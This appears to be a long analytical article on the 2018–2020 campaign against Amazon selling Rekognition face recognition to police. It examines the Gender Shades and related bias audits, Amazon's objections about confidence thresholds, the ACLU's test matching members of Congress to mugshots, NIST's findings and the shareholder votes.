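# The campaign against Amazon's sale of face recognition to police, and Karen Hao's 2020 account of it

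## What Hao's article reports and the campaign it describes

Rekognition is a service for analysing images and video that Amazon sells through its cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services. Amazon unveiled it in late 2016 and marketed it for uses including detecting offensive content, identifying celebrities and securing public safety, as Reuters reported in *Civil rights groups warn Amazon about government use of facial recognition* (2018). American police were among the buyers. From May 2018, civil liberties groups, academics, investors and some Amazon employees pressed the company to stop selling it to police, and for two years Amazon declined. On 10 June 2020, amid nationwide protests over racism in policing, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using the service for a year, as Vanian reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*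 (2020).

Two days later Karen Hao published *The two-year fight to stop Amazon from selling face recognition to the police* in MIT Technology Review. She presents the pause as the outcome of two years of research and outside pressure. Researchers had shown that the software made more mistakes on some people than on others, and activists had warned that police could abuse it even if it made none. Amazon resisted both until a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and the politics changed. Hao therefore credits both the long campaign and the reaction to Floyd's murder, though her headline mentions only the campaign.

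Hao relies on four people. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, co-wrote the audit that tested Rekognition. Meredith Whittaker, who cofounded and directed the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, accuses Amazon of trying to discredit the women who led that audit. Kade Crockford, who directed the technology programme at the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sees the pause as an implicit admission that the critics were right. Mutale Nkonde, an AI policy adviser and fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, points to IBM, which had left the face recognition business and written to members of Congress about it in the last days before the pause. In her view, this "really put Amazon in political danger", a remark that the Berkman Klein Center (2020) also posted.

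Amazon did not answer Hao's request for comment. All four interviewees are critics of the company, and two of them worked for organisations that had signed the campaign's first letter. The article is therefore weakest on what happened inside Amazon, where Hao relies mostly on outsiders' inferences from the company's public acts, though this doesn't make the story wrong.

Hao describes Raji as having worked on *Gender Shades*, which is easily confused with a later audit, *Actionable Auditing*. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, but not from Amazon. Raji and Buolamwini wrote *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which extended the test to Amazon.

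### Rekognition and its police customers

Rekognition performs both facial analysis and facial recognition. Facial analysis estimates attributes of a single face, such as gender or a smile, without identifying the person. It includes Amazon's "emotion detection" feature, which in 2019 sorted faces into seven moods, including "Calm" and "Confused". Facial recognition matches a face to other images, either to verify that two pictures show the same person or to find a person in a database. The software turns each face into a long string of numbers, compares it with the strings already on file, and returns the closest ones with a confidence score for each. A customer can set a confidence threshold and discard every result below it.

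An error in facial analysis puts the wrong label on a face. The recognition error that most worries defence lawyers is a false match, which can attach an innocent person's name to a suspect's picture. Both audits measured gender classification, a form of facial analysis, but the police wanted Rekognition for matching faces. Amazon later based much of its defence on that difference.

The first American police agency known to use Rekognition was the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, outside Portland. Chris Adzima, an analyst there, had been discussing with colleagues for about a week how to search the county's booking photographs when Amazon announced the service. Government Technology dates the adoption to December 2016, but the Washington Post puts it in late 2017, in a report that the Daily Herald carried as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local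 police*. The two dates may refer to different stages, since Adzima ran searches for his colleagues for a time before deputies began searching from their patrol cars. Adzima's team uploaded some 300,000 mug shots going back to 2001, and indexing them took about three days, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff's Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. The county paid about $700 for the first big upload and about $7 a month after that.

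A deputy would submit a face from a security camera, a social media account or a phone, and always get back five faces from the jail's records, however poor the match. When an earlier version returned nothing, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong, so Adzima set the number at five and removed the confidence scores. Amazon told police in its guidelines to use only matches at 99% confidence, but the deputies could not see whether a match met that standard. Their office also let them search with artists' sketches.

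It is hard to establish how well any of this worked. Deputies logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, and officials credited the software with dozens of arrests. But deputies did not have to mention a search in their arrest reports, and a public-records request turned up nine case reports that mentioned one. By spring 2019 nobody had gone to court claiming that a mistaken match had led to an arrest. This is weak reassurance, because a defendant might never learn that a search took place.

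Orlando, Florida, tried a more ambitious system, in which officers would upload a photograph and receive an alert when that face appeared on a live camera. The city ran a pilot in two phases, from December 2017 to June 2018 and from October 2018 to July 2019, with police volunteers as the search targets, but never got as far as testing the system on a face. The city's chief information officer told Orlando Weekly during the second phase that there was still no reliable video stream. Bandwidth allowed one camera at a time at best, and a person who had helped with the installation said the cameras hung so high that they mostly caught the tops of heads.

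Amazon had claimed much more than that record shows. In spring 2018, the company said Rekognition was searching for "people of interest" in real time through cameras all over Orlando, and the campaigners believed it. Real-time search was the use that alarmed them most, and it did not work in the one American city that openly tried it. The search of old mug shots in Oregon did work, with fewer safeguards than Amazon recommended.

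Hao also calls Amazon the largest provider of face recognition to law enforcement. This looks doubtful for the whole market, though it may well be true among the three companies that announced withdrawals in June 2020 (IBM, Amazon and Microsoft). In 2019 Orlando Weekly could name only two police clients of Amazon, Washington County and Orlando, while Georgetown researchers had found at least 52 state or local agencies that had at some point used systems from federal contractors or surveillance firms. Outsiders could not settle the matter because Amazon had not published a list of its government customers.

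### The campaign to spring 2020

The public fight began on 22 May 2018, when the ACLU released emails between Amazon and its police customers. ACLU branches had spent six months obtaining them through public-records requests, according to *Emails Show How Amazon Is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. The emails showed that Amazon was closely involved in its customers' work. Amazon had promised Orlando free consulting, helped Washington County with technical problems, and offered to introduce the county to a maker of police body cameras, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*. The county had signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for a look at Amazon's product plans, and later cited the agreement as a reason to withhold documents. The ACLU asked both places for records of any public discussion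 before they acquired the service, and for any rules protecting people's rights. Neither identified any. One county employee had warned in an email that the ACLU might see "the government getting in bed with big data".

On the same day, the ACLU, five of its state affiliates and 35 other organisations wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, demanding that he stop providing Rekognition to governments. The copy that Human Rights Watch published lists Whittaker's employer, AI Now, and Crockford's, the ACLU of Massachusetts, among the signatories. The signatories objected that police could use a working system to follow protesters, track immigrants and watch neighbourhoods that already had too much policing. The letter does not mention error rates.

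This complicates the order of events in Hao's article. Raji tells her that face recognition can harm people by failing, because higher error rates put people of colour at greater risk, and also by working, when police use an accurate system against a community. Raji says *Gender Shades* exposed the first harm and so made it possible to debate the second. That may be true of IBM, Hao's example, but the coalition against Amazon made the second argument from the start, before any outside audit of Rekognition had appeared. Campaigners raised accuracy alongside it, and by June the ACLU of Washington (2018) was telling the public both that facial recognition misidentified African Americans and women and that Rekognition would make mass surveillance cheap.

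On 15 June 2018, 20 groups of shareholders wrote to Bezos, according to a Gizmodo report that the privacy blogger Dissent excerpted in *Amazon Shareholders Call for Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Facial Recognition* (2018). Their concerns were partly commercial. They warned of "increasing financial risk for shareholders", in a passage the ACLU quoted when it published the *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018). Three days later campaigners delivered the letter to Amazon's Seattle headquarters, along with more than 150,000 petition signatures and a coalition letter that nearly 70 organisations supported by then. The Congressional Black Caucus also wrote to Bezos, as did more than 100 Amazon employees. The employees' letter opposed sales to police and had over 450 signatures by October, according to an article by Trevor Timm that Dissent (2018) also excerpted.

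Orlando's first contract ran out the same month. The city told reporters only that the contract "remains expired" and, as Fortune (2018) noted, left open the possibility of reinstating it. The city resumed the pilot in October.

Hao also places the audit of Rekognition in June 2018, but *Actionable Auditing* gives the date of Raji and Buolamwini's test as 21 August 2018. Buolamwini wrote to Amazon in June. By the time of the test, the employees, the shareholders and the coalition had all made their demands, and the ACLU had published its own test in July, in which Rekognition falsely matched members of Congress to mug shots. The audit therefore cannot explain these earlier actions, but it gave the campaign new evidence.

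Amazon made only minor concessions. It removed police body cameras from its promotional material after the ACLU complained. In 2019, after questions from the Washington Post, it added to its guidelines that officers should review every match by hand before detaining anyone. It did not meet the main demand, and its executives argued, according to the report in the Daily Herald, that a new technology should not be banned just because somebody might abuse it. On 15 January 2019 the coalition repeated its demands from the previous May in another letter, which Human Rights Watch (2019) published. When *Actionable Auditing* came out that month, Amazon attacked it in two blog posts, and nearly 80 AI researchers responded with an open letter that defended the audit and called for an end to sales to police.

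The shareholders had turned their letter into proposals for Amazon's annual meeting on 22 May 2019. Amazon raised objections with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, but failed to keep the proposals off the ballot, as Guliani (2019) told a House committee in the ACLU's testimony on the day of the meeting. One proposal was conditional, though the press generally called it a ban. According to CNN's *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren't going away* (2019), it asked the board to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless a third-party evaluation found that the tool did not contribute to violations of civil and human rights. The other asked only for an independent study of the risks to privacy and civil rights.

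Both failed, by very different margins. The 2019 percentages below come from GeekWire, which followed Amazon's practice of counting abstentions as votes against. The 2020 percentages are calculated the same way from the vote counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2020), its official report of that year's meeting.

| Year | Shareholder proposal | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Stop government sales of Rekognition, with conditions | 2.4% |
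| 2019 | Independent study of Rekognition | 27.6% |
| 2019 | Report on products that promote hate speech | 26.9% |
| 2019 | Report on food waste | 25.5% |
| 2020 | Report on customer use of certain technologies | 31.8% |
| 2020 | Report on potential customer misuse of certain technologies | 31.7% |
| 2020 | Report on food waste | 31.7% |

The organisers saw the study vote as a breakthrough. Bezos controlled 16% of the votes, as Dastin noted in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote* (2019). *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*, by Open MIC, the group that had organised the proposal, puts support for the study at 37% when his shares are left out. That was a lot of dissent for Amazon, where outside proposals had often done far worse.

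However, in both years Amazon's investors supported a request for a report on face recognition about as much as they supported one for a report on food waste. Almost none voted to restrict sales of Rekognition the one time they could. Many of them seem to have favoured disclosure in general, and we can't tell from the votes how many objected to Rekognition in particular.

No shareholder proposal in 2020 asked Amazon to stop sales. The two in the table asked for another independent study of Rekognition and for a report on how Amazon checked its customers. Supporters of the second proposal wrote in Open MIC's *Amazon customer due diligence resolution 2020* (2020) that a sheriff's office in Oregon had used the technology in ways Amazon warned against. Excluding insiders' shares, each proposal won about 40% of the vote, according to SOC Investment Group (2020), slightly more than the study proposal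 had won a year earlier. Shareholders met on 27 May 2020, two days after George Floyd's murder. Big investors usually vote before a meeting, so the result mostly reflects opinion from before the protests. Amazon was still selling Rekognition to the police at the time.

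## The audits and what they measured

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini built an art installation that let people move coloured patterns across a wall by moving their heads. The commercial head-tracking software worked unreliably on darker-skinned people, so her team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini then submitted photographs of herself to commercial programs. In several cases the programs found no face, and when they found one, they got her gender wrong. One person's photographs prove little about a product, so she set out to measure the problem on a large set of faces.

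### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Researchers normally judge face software by its score on a benchmark, a shared set of photographs. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined who was in those photographs. In LFW, a collection of celebrity faces that had long been the standard test, an estimated 77.5% of the faces were male and 83.5% were white. One system's developers had reported 97.35% accuracy on LFW without breaking the figure down by race or gender.

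Two newer benchmarks were also lopsided. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2% of Adience and 79.6% of IJB-A, although IJB-A's creators had aimed for geographic diversity. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A program could get the gender of a third of those women wrong and still score above 98%.

The way researchers collected photographs could make this worse. Many ran a face-detection program over a huge set of images and kept the faces it found, so the kinds of faces it tended to miss were also missing from the test.

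Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own benchmark, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of members of parliament. The members were public figures, and their governments had posted the photographs under permissive licences. The researchers picked countries with many women in parliament and with populations near opposite ends of the skin-tone range: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa at the darker end, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden at the lighter end. Of the 1,270 faces, 21.3% were darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men.

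"Gender Shades" labelled skin type rather than race, because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones and racial categories change from country to country. Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms" and the photograph. For skin, they used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. It is coarse for dark skin, since three of its types cover people usually seen as white. They merged types I to III into a lighter group and types IV to VI into a darker one, partly because anyone judging skin from a photograph can easily be one type off.

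### The 2017 results

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which labelled each face male or female. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service mislabelled.

| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
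| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could have advertised the overall accuracy, between 88% and 94%, without anyone noticing a problem. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have helped, but it would have wrongly suggested a general difficulty with dark skin. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but nearly all of them were women, and it made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group. This is the case for splitting results by both skin type and gender, which Buolamwini and Gebru call an intersectional evaluation.

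The errors were even more common among women with the darkest skin, type VI on the scale. MIT News reported that two of the three services mislabelled 46.5% and 46.8% of these women, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality could explain the gap in error rates by looking at South Africa alone. Most of the lighter-skinned people in the full set were European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose. The set included 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members of South Africa's parliament, photographed with consistent lighting and poses and at a resolution comparable to the European portraits. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and nobody else in this subset. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of these women and IBM 33.1%, and no service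 mislabelled any lighter-skinned woman. The subset had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10%, but that is still far below the rates for darker-skinned women.

So differences between the parliaments' photographs don't explain the gap. Skin colour may not explain it either. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that dark skin might go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) supports this. It altered the skin type in photographs while keeping everything else fixed, and found a minimal effect on the classification.

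Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, noted that almost no light-skinned women in the PPB had short hair, so a program that relied on long hair to recognise women would do worse on the darker-skinned ones. Using artificial faces that differed in chosen attributes, they found that errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but found no consistent effect of skin tone. All four researchers had affiliations with Amazon Web Services, and they tested two classifiers they had trained themselves, not commercial products. In contrast, *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) found that models classified faces as more feminine when the skin became lighter.

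IBM's product got the gender of a third of these women wrong, whatever the cause. The dispute over the cause matters to an engineer trying to fix the product, because adding more dark-skinned women to the training data may achieve little if the new pictures all show long hair.

### Telling the companies, then the public

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. *Gender Shades* followed much the same procedure, which *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) set out as a model for other auditors. On 19 December 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (Face++) received a version of the paper that named no companies, to keep each firm's results private from its rivals. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, about seven weeks later, and the authors presented the paper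 at a conference on 24 February. When the results became public, Buolamwini also presented IBM's figures for its updated service.

Raji and Buolamwini argue that naming several competitors at once was important. Earlier auditors had often kept vendors anonymous, so the public did not know which companies to press, or had tested a single company, which then had no rival to fall behind. If three competitors all know that the others have bad results, each has a reason to fix its product first. Several names also make a better news story. The auditors did not need any company's cooperation, because they used the services through the same interface as any software developer.

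### The retest and Amazon's errors

All three companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini tested the new versions on the PPB, along with two services they had not tested before, Rekognition and that of Kairos, a small face recognition company. The table shows the error gap, in percentage points, between each service's worst-served and best-served groups.

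| Service | Error gap in 2017 | Error gap in August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 |

Microsoft and Face++ had nearly closed their accuracy gaps. IBM had released a new version first but improved the least, and its service still mislabelled about one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon's results in 2018 were similar to its competitors' results from 2017.

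Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, or about 110 errors on 1,270 faces. About 271 of the faces belonged to darker-skinned women, and Rekognition mislabelled 31.37% of them, or roughly 85. So about a fifth of the faces accounted for about three-quarters of the errors. The remaining 25 or so errors were on some 610 darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women, and none were on the roughly 385 lighter-skinned men. (These counts are approximate, partly because the auditors left out any face that a service failed to detect.) Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large, since the usual margin of error around 31% for a sample of 271 is between five and six points.

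Amazon objected to how the auditors ran this test, particularly how they handled confidence thresholds. The dispute affects how well the 31.37% figure reflects Rekognition's performance in use. It matters less for the comparison between companies, because the auditors treated all five services the same way.

### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

Researchers still cite the retest as evidence that public audits can prompt companies to change, as in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). In August 2018, the companies that *Gender Shades* had named had smaller gaps than the two it had not, Amazon and Kairos. But to show that naming caused this, one would want to see the named companies improve more than the unnamed ones over the same period. Nobody had run Amazon's or Kairos's service on the PPB in 2017, so we don't know how much their gaps had changed by 2018. Raji and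 Buolamwini acknowledge this.

The evidence that the audit prompted the companies' changes is weakest for IBM. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. If so, IBM started around mid-2017, half a year before it received the findings. Puri added that IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly, so the audit may still have affected what IBM tested and when it released the result.

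In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had revised the training and test data for its facial recognition system and cut errors on darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. Both Microsoft and IBM referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates.

The largest gains went to darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out. This is weaker evidence of the audit's effect than it seems, because almost any general improvement would have helped them more than lighter-skinned men, whose error rates were already below 1%.

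The best evidence that public naming led to repairs came later, from *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020). It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on new photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. By then auditors had publicly named Microsoft and Amazon for their gender classification, but never Clarifai. Microsoft's error gap was 0.25 points and Amazon's was 0.50, while Clarifai's was 19.10. There were 20 photographs of each celebrity, or 400 per group, so Amazon's gap amounts to two extra mistakes. Amazon's gap had therefore shrunk after auditors named it, as the earlier targets' gaps had. Clarifai is only one company and may have differed from the other two in many ways, but it seems likely that naming at least sped up the repairs.

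The celebrity test also helps show whether the companies had merely tuned their products to the PPB. The auditors had not shared the benchmark with any company between the two audits, but *Gender Shades* contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the benchmark, and IBM tested its new model on a replica. Microsoft's and Amazon's services also did well on celebrities, so their improvement was not confined to the parliamentarians. However, the companies may have trained on pictures of celebrities, which are widely available online.

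*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues, 2024) used photographs of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries and grouped Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies as the Global South. Amazon's service labelled 98.81% of the men from those countries correctly, but only 82.11% of the women. For women from the other four countries, the figure was 95.37%. Microsoft labelled 88.35% of the Global South women correctly, and Face++ only 61.25%. All three services scored above 99% on the celebrity photographs from *Saving Face*. The cricketer set contained only 369 women from the Global South, and region is a rough stand-in for skin type, so these results can't be compared directly with those from the PPB. Still, they showed the same pattern as earlier results, on faces that no audit had used before.

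Nobody can now repeat the original audit in full. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) notes that Microsoft's service no longer offered gender recognition and that IBM had retired its own. The audits may have contributed to this loss of access. Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and that Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after appearing in *Actionable Auditing*. Such restrictions stop some developers from using a flawed product, but also make it harder to test while large customers may still be using it.

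### What an accuracy audit leaves out

In the October 2019 test, Raji and colleagues also had the services estimate each celebrity's age, and counted an answer as correct if it fell within eight years. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 29.47 percentage points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and both services did worst on darker-skinned women. The researchers suggest that companies may repair only the tasks on which somebody has publicly tested them, such as gender classification. They had no earlier measurement of age estimation to compare with, and some of the gap may come from age itself, because the four groups' average ages ranged from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men. Even so, both companies still had a large disparity in age estimation after almost eliminating the one in gender classification.

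Fixing gender classification also does not necessarily improve face matching, the task that mattered to the police. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that differences between demographic groups persisted in the US government's tests of software that checks whether two pictures show the same person.

A narrow audit can also encourage a harmful fix. If a system was trained on too few dark-skinned faces, the obvious remedy is to collect more of them. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of over a million annotated photographs meant to make face recognition less biased. Hao says this backfired when people learned that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had published them under licences that allowed reuse, but neither they nor the people in the pictures had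 agreed to help train face recognition. In Raji's account, the episode led IBM to discover many more problems with the technology before leaving the market.

Raji and colleagues also describe a start-up that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government to harvest millions of citizens' faces, partly from surveillance cameras and a national database. They apply the same criticism to their own work. The celebrities in their test set had not consented to being in it. The source contained far fewer Black celebrities than white ones, so balancing the groups made a Black celebrity's picture about twice as likely to be included as a white celebrity's.

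This does not mean that the auditors should have ignored the errors. *Gender Shades* did not recommend scraping Flickr, and it called for mechanisms of consent and redress. But an error rate gives a company no reason to care where its data came from, and once the rate is low, the company can present the matter as closed.

Raji also argued that face recognition can harm people when it works, a problem that more data cannot solve. On Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), she gave the example of tenants in a rent-controlled building in Brooklyn whose landlord wanted to install face recognition. She had assumed they might be worried about accuracy or privacy, but when she talked to them, she found they mostly feared the landlord would use the system to monitor their comings and goings. The landlord had an incentive to evict them, and a more accurate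 system would have made the monitoring easier.

Some critics think nobody should be trying to perfect gender classification. *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the services of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. The PPB could not have revealed this, since its labels were also only male and female. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Silva and Valença, 2026) compares Rekognition, Face++ and Google's image service without measuring accuracy. It praises Google for removing gender labels altogether and criticises Amazon and Face++ for disclosing too little about their training data.

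By the time of *Saving Face*, some American legislators were proposing to use audits like *Gender Shades* to decide whether to accredit face recognition products. Raji and colleagues opposed this, arguing that a bad result can be a reason to halt a deployment but a good result is never enough to justify one.

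## Amazon's objections and the auditors' replies

Amazon answered *Actionable Auditing* the day after it came out in January 2019. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the paper and the New York Times article about it misleading. He objected that the auditors had tested facial analysis instead of facial recognition, had not disclosed a confidence threshold and had used an old version of the software. He also said Amazon could not reproduce their results. On 7 February Michael Punke, who ran global public policy at AWS, wrote in *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation* that outside groups had misused Rekognition in every test and had refused to publish their data and settings.

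### Gender labels and face matching

According to Wood, facial analysis and facial recognition use different technology and different training data. He wrote that customers mainly use facial analysis to search catalogues of photographs, and that nobody should use it to judge how well Rekognition identifies suspects. Wood's complaint about wording was also fair, because the auditors wrote of exposing weaknesses in "commercial facial recognition products" but tested gender classification.

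The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, agreed with Amazon. ITIF's *Note to Press* mostly blamed journalists for using a result about gender labels to cast doubt on a product that police bought for matching faces. ITIF added that police do not use software to determine the gender of the people they meet.

Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use gender to narrow a search, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, Buolamwini (2019) pointed a House committee to The Intercept's report that IBM had equipped New York's police with tools to search video for people by hair colour, skin tone and facial hair. This example shows that police had some use for facial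 analysis, but it is weak evidence about Rekognition because it involved another company's product.

In April 2019 a group of AI researchers backed the auditors in an open letter. It had 26 signatories when The Star reported it, around 45 by the time of Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition*, and nearly 80 by Hao's later count. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, also signed, so not all of them were disinterested. The researchers argued that developers can use facial recognition data to train facial analysis models, and that bias in one system is therefore "cause for concern in the other", as VentureBeat quoted them.

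Better evidence came in December 2019 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. They agreed with Amazon that gender classification works differently from face matching. They also wrote that the two studies people usually cited as proof of biased face recognition had not tested recognition.

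But they also found large disparities when they tested matching directly. The rate of false matches often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In American mug shots, the false match rate was highest for American Indians and elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men. The rate of missed matches varied much less, usually by a factor below three, and in the mug shots it was lowest for white and African American faces. However, a few developers' most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches.

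Amazon was not in the NIST study because it had not submitted an algorithm. Wood had said that Rekognition ran on many AWS servers and that nobody could download it to test it elsewhere. Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud but still submitted algorithms, so running in the cloud did not prevent a company from taking part. NIST tested prototypes, which may differ from the products customers buy. It was still finding differences between groups in its tests as of September 2026.

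Amazon was right that a 31.37% error rate in classifying gender doesn't measure how often Rekognition matches the wrong person. But the company had no independent evidence that its matching worked equally well for everyone, and after the NIST study it would have been unwise to assume so.

### What a confidence threshold changes

Rekognition attaches a confidence score to each gender label. According to ITIF, Amazon's documentation recommended accepting only scores of 99% or more where a mistake could harm the person in the picture. The auditors disclosed no threshold because they used none. They counted whichever label, male or female, had the higher score.

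IBM's results show how much this can matter. IBM tested its updated service on its own replica of the PPB and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. They discovered that IBM had counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. (ITIF cites the same two numbers but wrongly places the 16.97% in the first audit. It comes from the second.)

Suppose a program labels 1,000 women and gets 170 of them wrong, an error rate of 17%. If only 600 of its answers reach 99% confidence, and 20 of those are wrong, counting only the confident answers gives an error rate of 3.3%. The program has not improved, and at that threshold it gives no usable answer for 400 women.

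That can still be a safeguard if the customer handles the 400 some other way. But a comparison between groups has to include the number of discarded answers as well as the error rate. If the threshold discards 40% of the answers for darker-skinned women and 2% of those for lighter-skinned men, the product works much worse for the women even when the two error rates are equal.

Buolamwini made two other points about thresholds. Software can be highly confident and wrong, and people often leave the default settings alone.

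The 31.37% figure is best read as the error rate for a customer who accepts every answer. The rate would probably have been lower at a 99% confidence threshold, as it was for IBM. Wood wrote that results were "much different" at the recommended threshold, but he gave no error rate for darker-skinned women at any threshold.

### The test on members of Congress

Amazon had made the threshold argument six months earlier, about a test that did use facial recognition. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) described how the ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for every member of the House and Senate, using Amazon's default settings. The test cost $12.33 and matched 28 members to pictures of other people.

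Nearly 40% of the false matches, about 11 of 28, were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Rekognition therefore misidentified roughly one in ten members of colour, compared with one in 25 white members. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

The cause of the disparity is less clear. If people of colour were overrepresented in the arrest photographs, members of Congress of colour would have had more lookalikes to be confused with, even if the software was equally accurate on all faces. The test would still be realistic, because police also search databases of arrest photographs.

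The default threshold was 80%. Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replied the next day that this was good for general use, but that police should use 99%. In another statement responding to the same test, quoted by Gizmodo, Amazon called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but told police to use at least 95%.

A higher threshold can only remove matches, so the ACLU would have found no more than 28 mistakes at 99%. The test doesn't measure how Rekognition performs under Amazon's recommended settings. But Amazon had chosen the 80% default, and a police department that never changed it would have got the same results as the ACLU.

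Washington County's deputies, who saw no confidence scores, did not follow the recommendation either. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson for the sheriff's office told Gizmodo. The office said it treated results as leads and that its policy forbade investigators from acting on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County had written that Rekognition's documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

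Amazon told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% threshold did not count as irresponsible use, and would not say whether it tracked its customers' settings. This weakens Wood's and Punke's claim that Amazon had received no reports of police misusing Rekognition in more than two years. Amazon also had little basis for blaming the ACLU for its choice of setting, since it allowed police to use the same setting or none at all.

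The NIST study covers searches like Washington County's, in which the software always returns a fixed number of faces. If the person is not in the database, all of those faces are wrong. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the software's false match rate then do not matter, and that the outcome depends on how well a human reviewer rejects the wrong faces. They cite evidence that people vary in this ability and are often bad at it. The sheriff's office relied on human judgment as its safeguard, but the ACLU, the auditors and Amazon had all tested only the software.

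### The old version and the missing data

The auditors ran their test in August 2018, Amazon released what Wood called "a significant set of improvements" in November, and the paper appeared in January. Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched. Amazon was probably right that it had improved the product, since its error gap on the celebrity photographs was only half a percentage point in October 2019. Those results don't show whether the November version or a later one produced the improvement. The finding still applies to the version Amazon was selling in August 2018.

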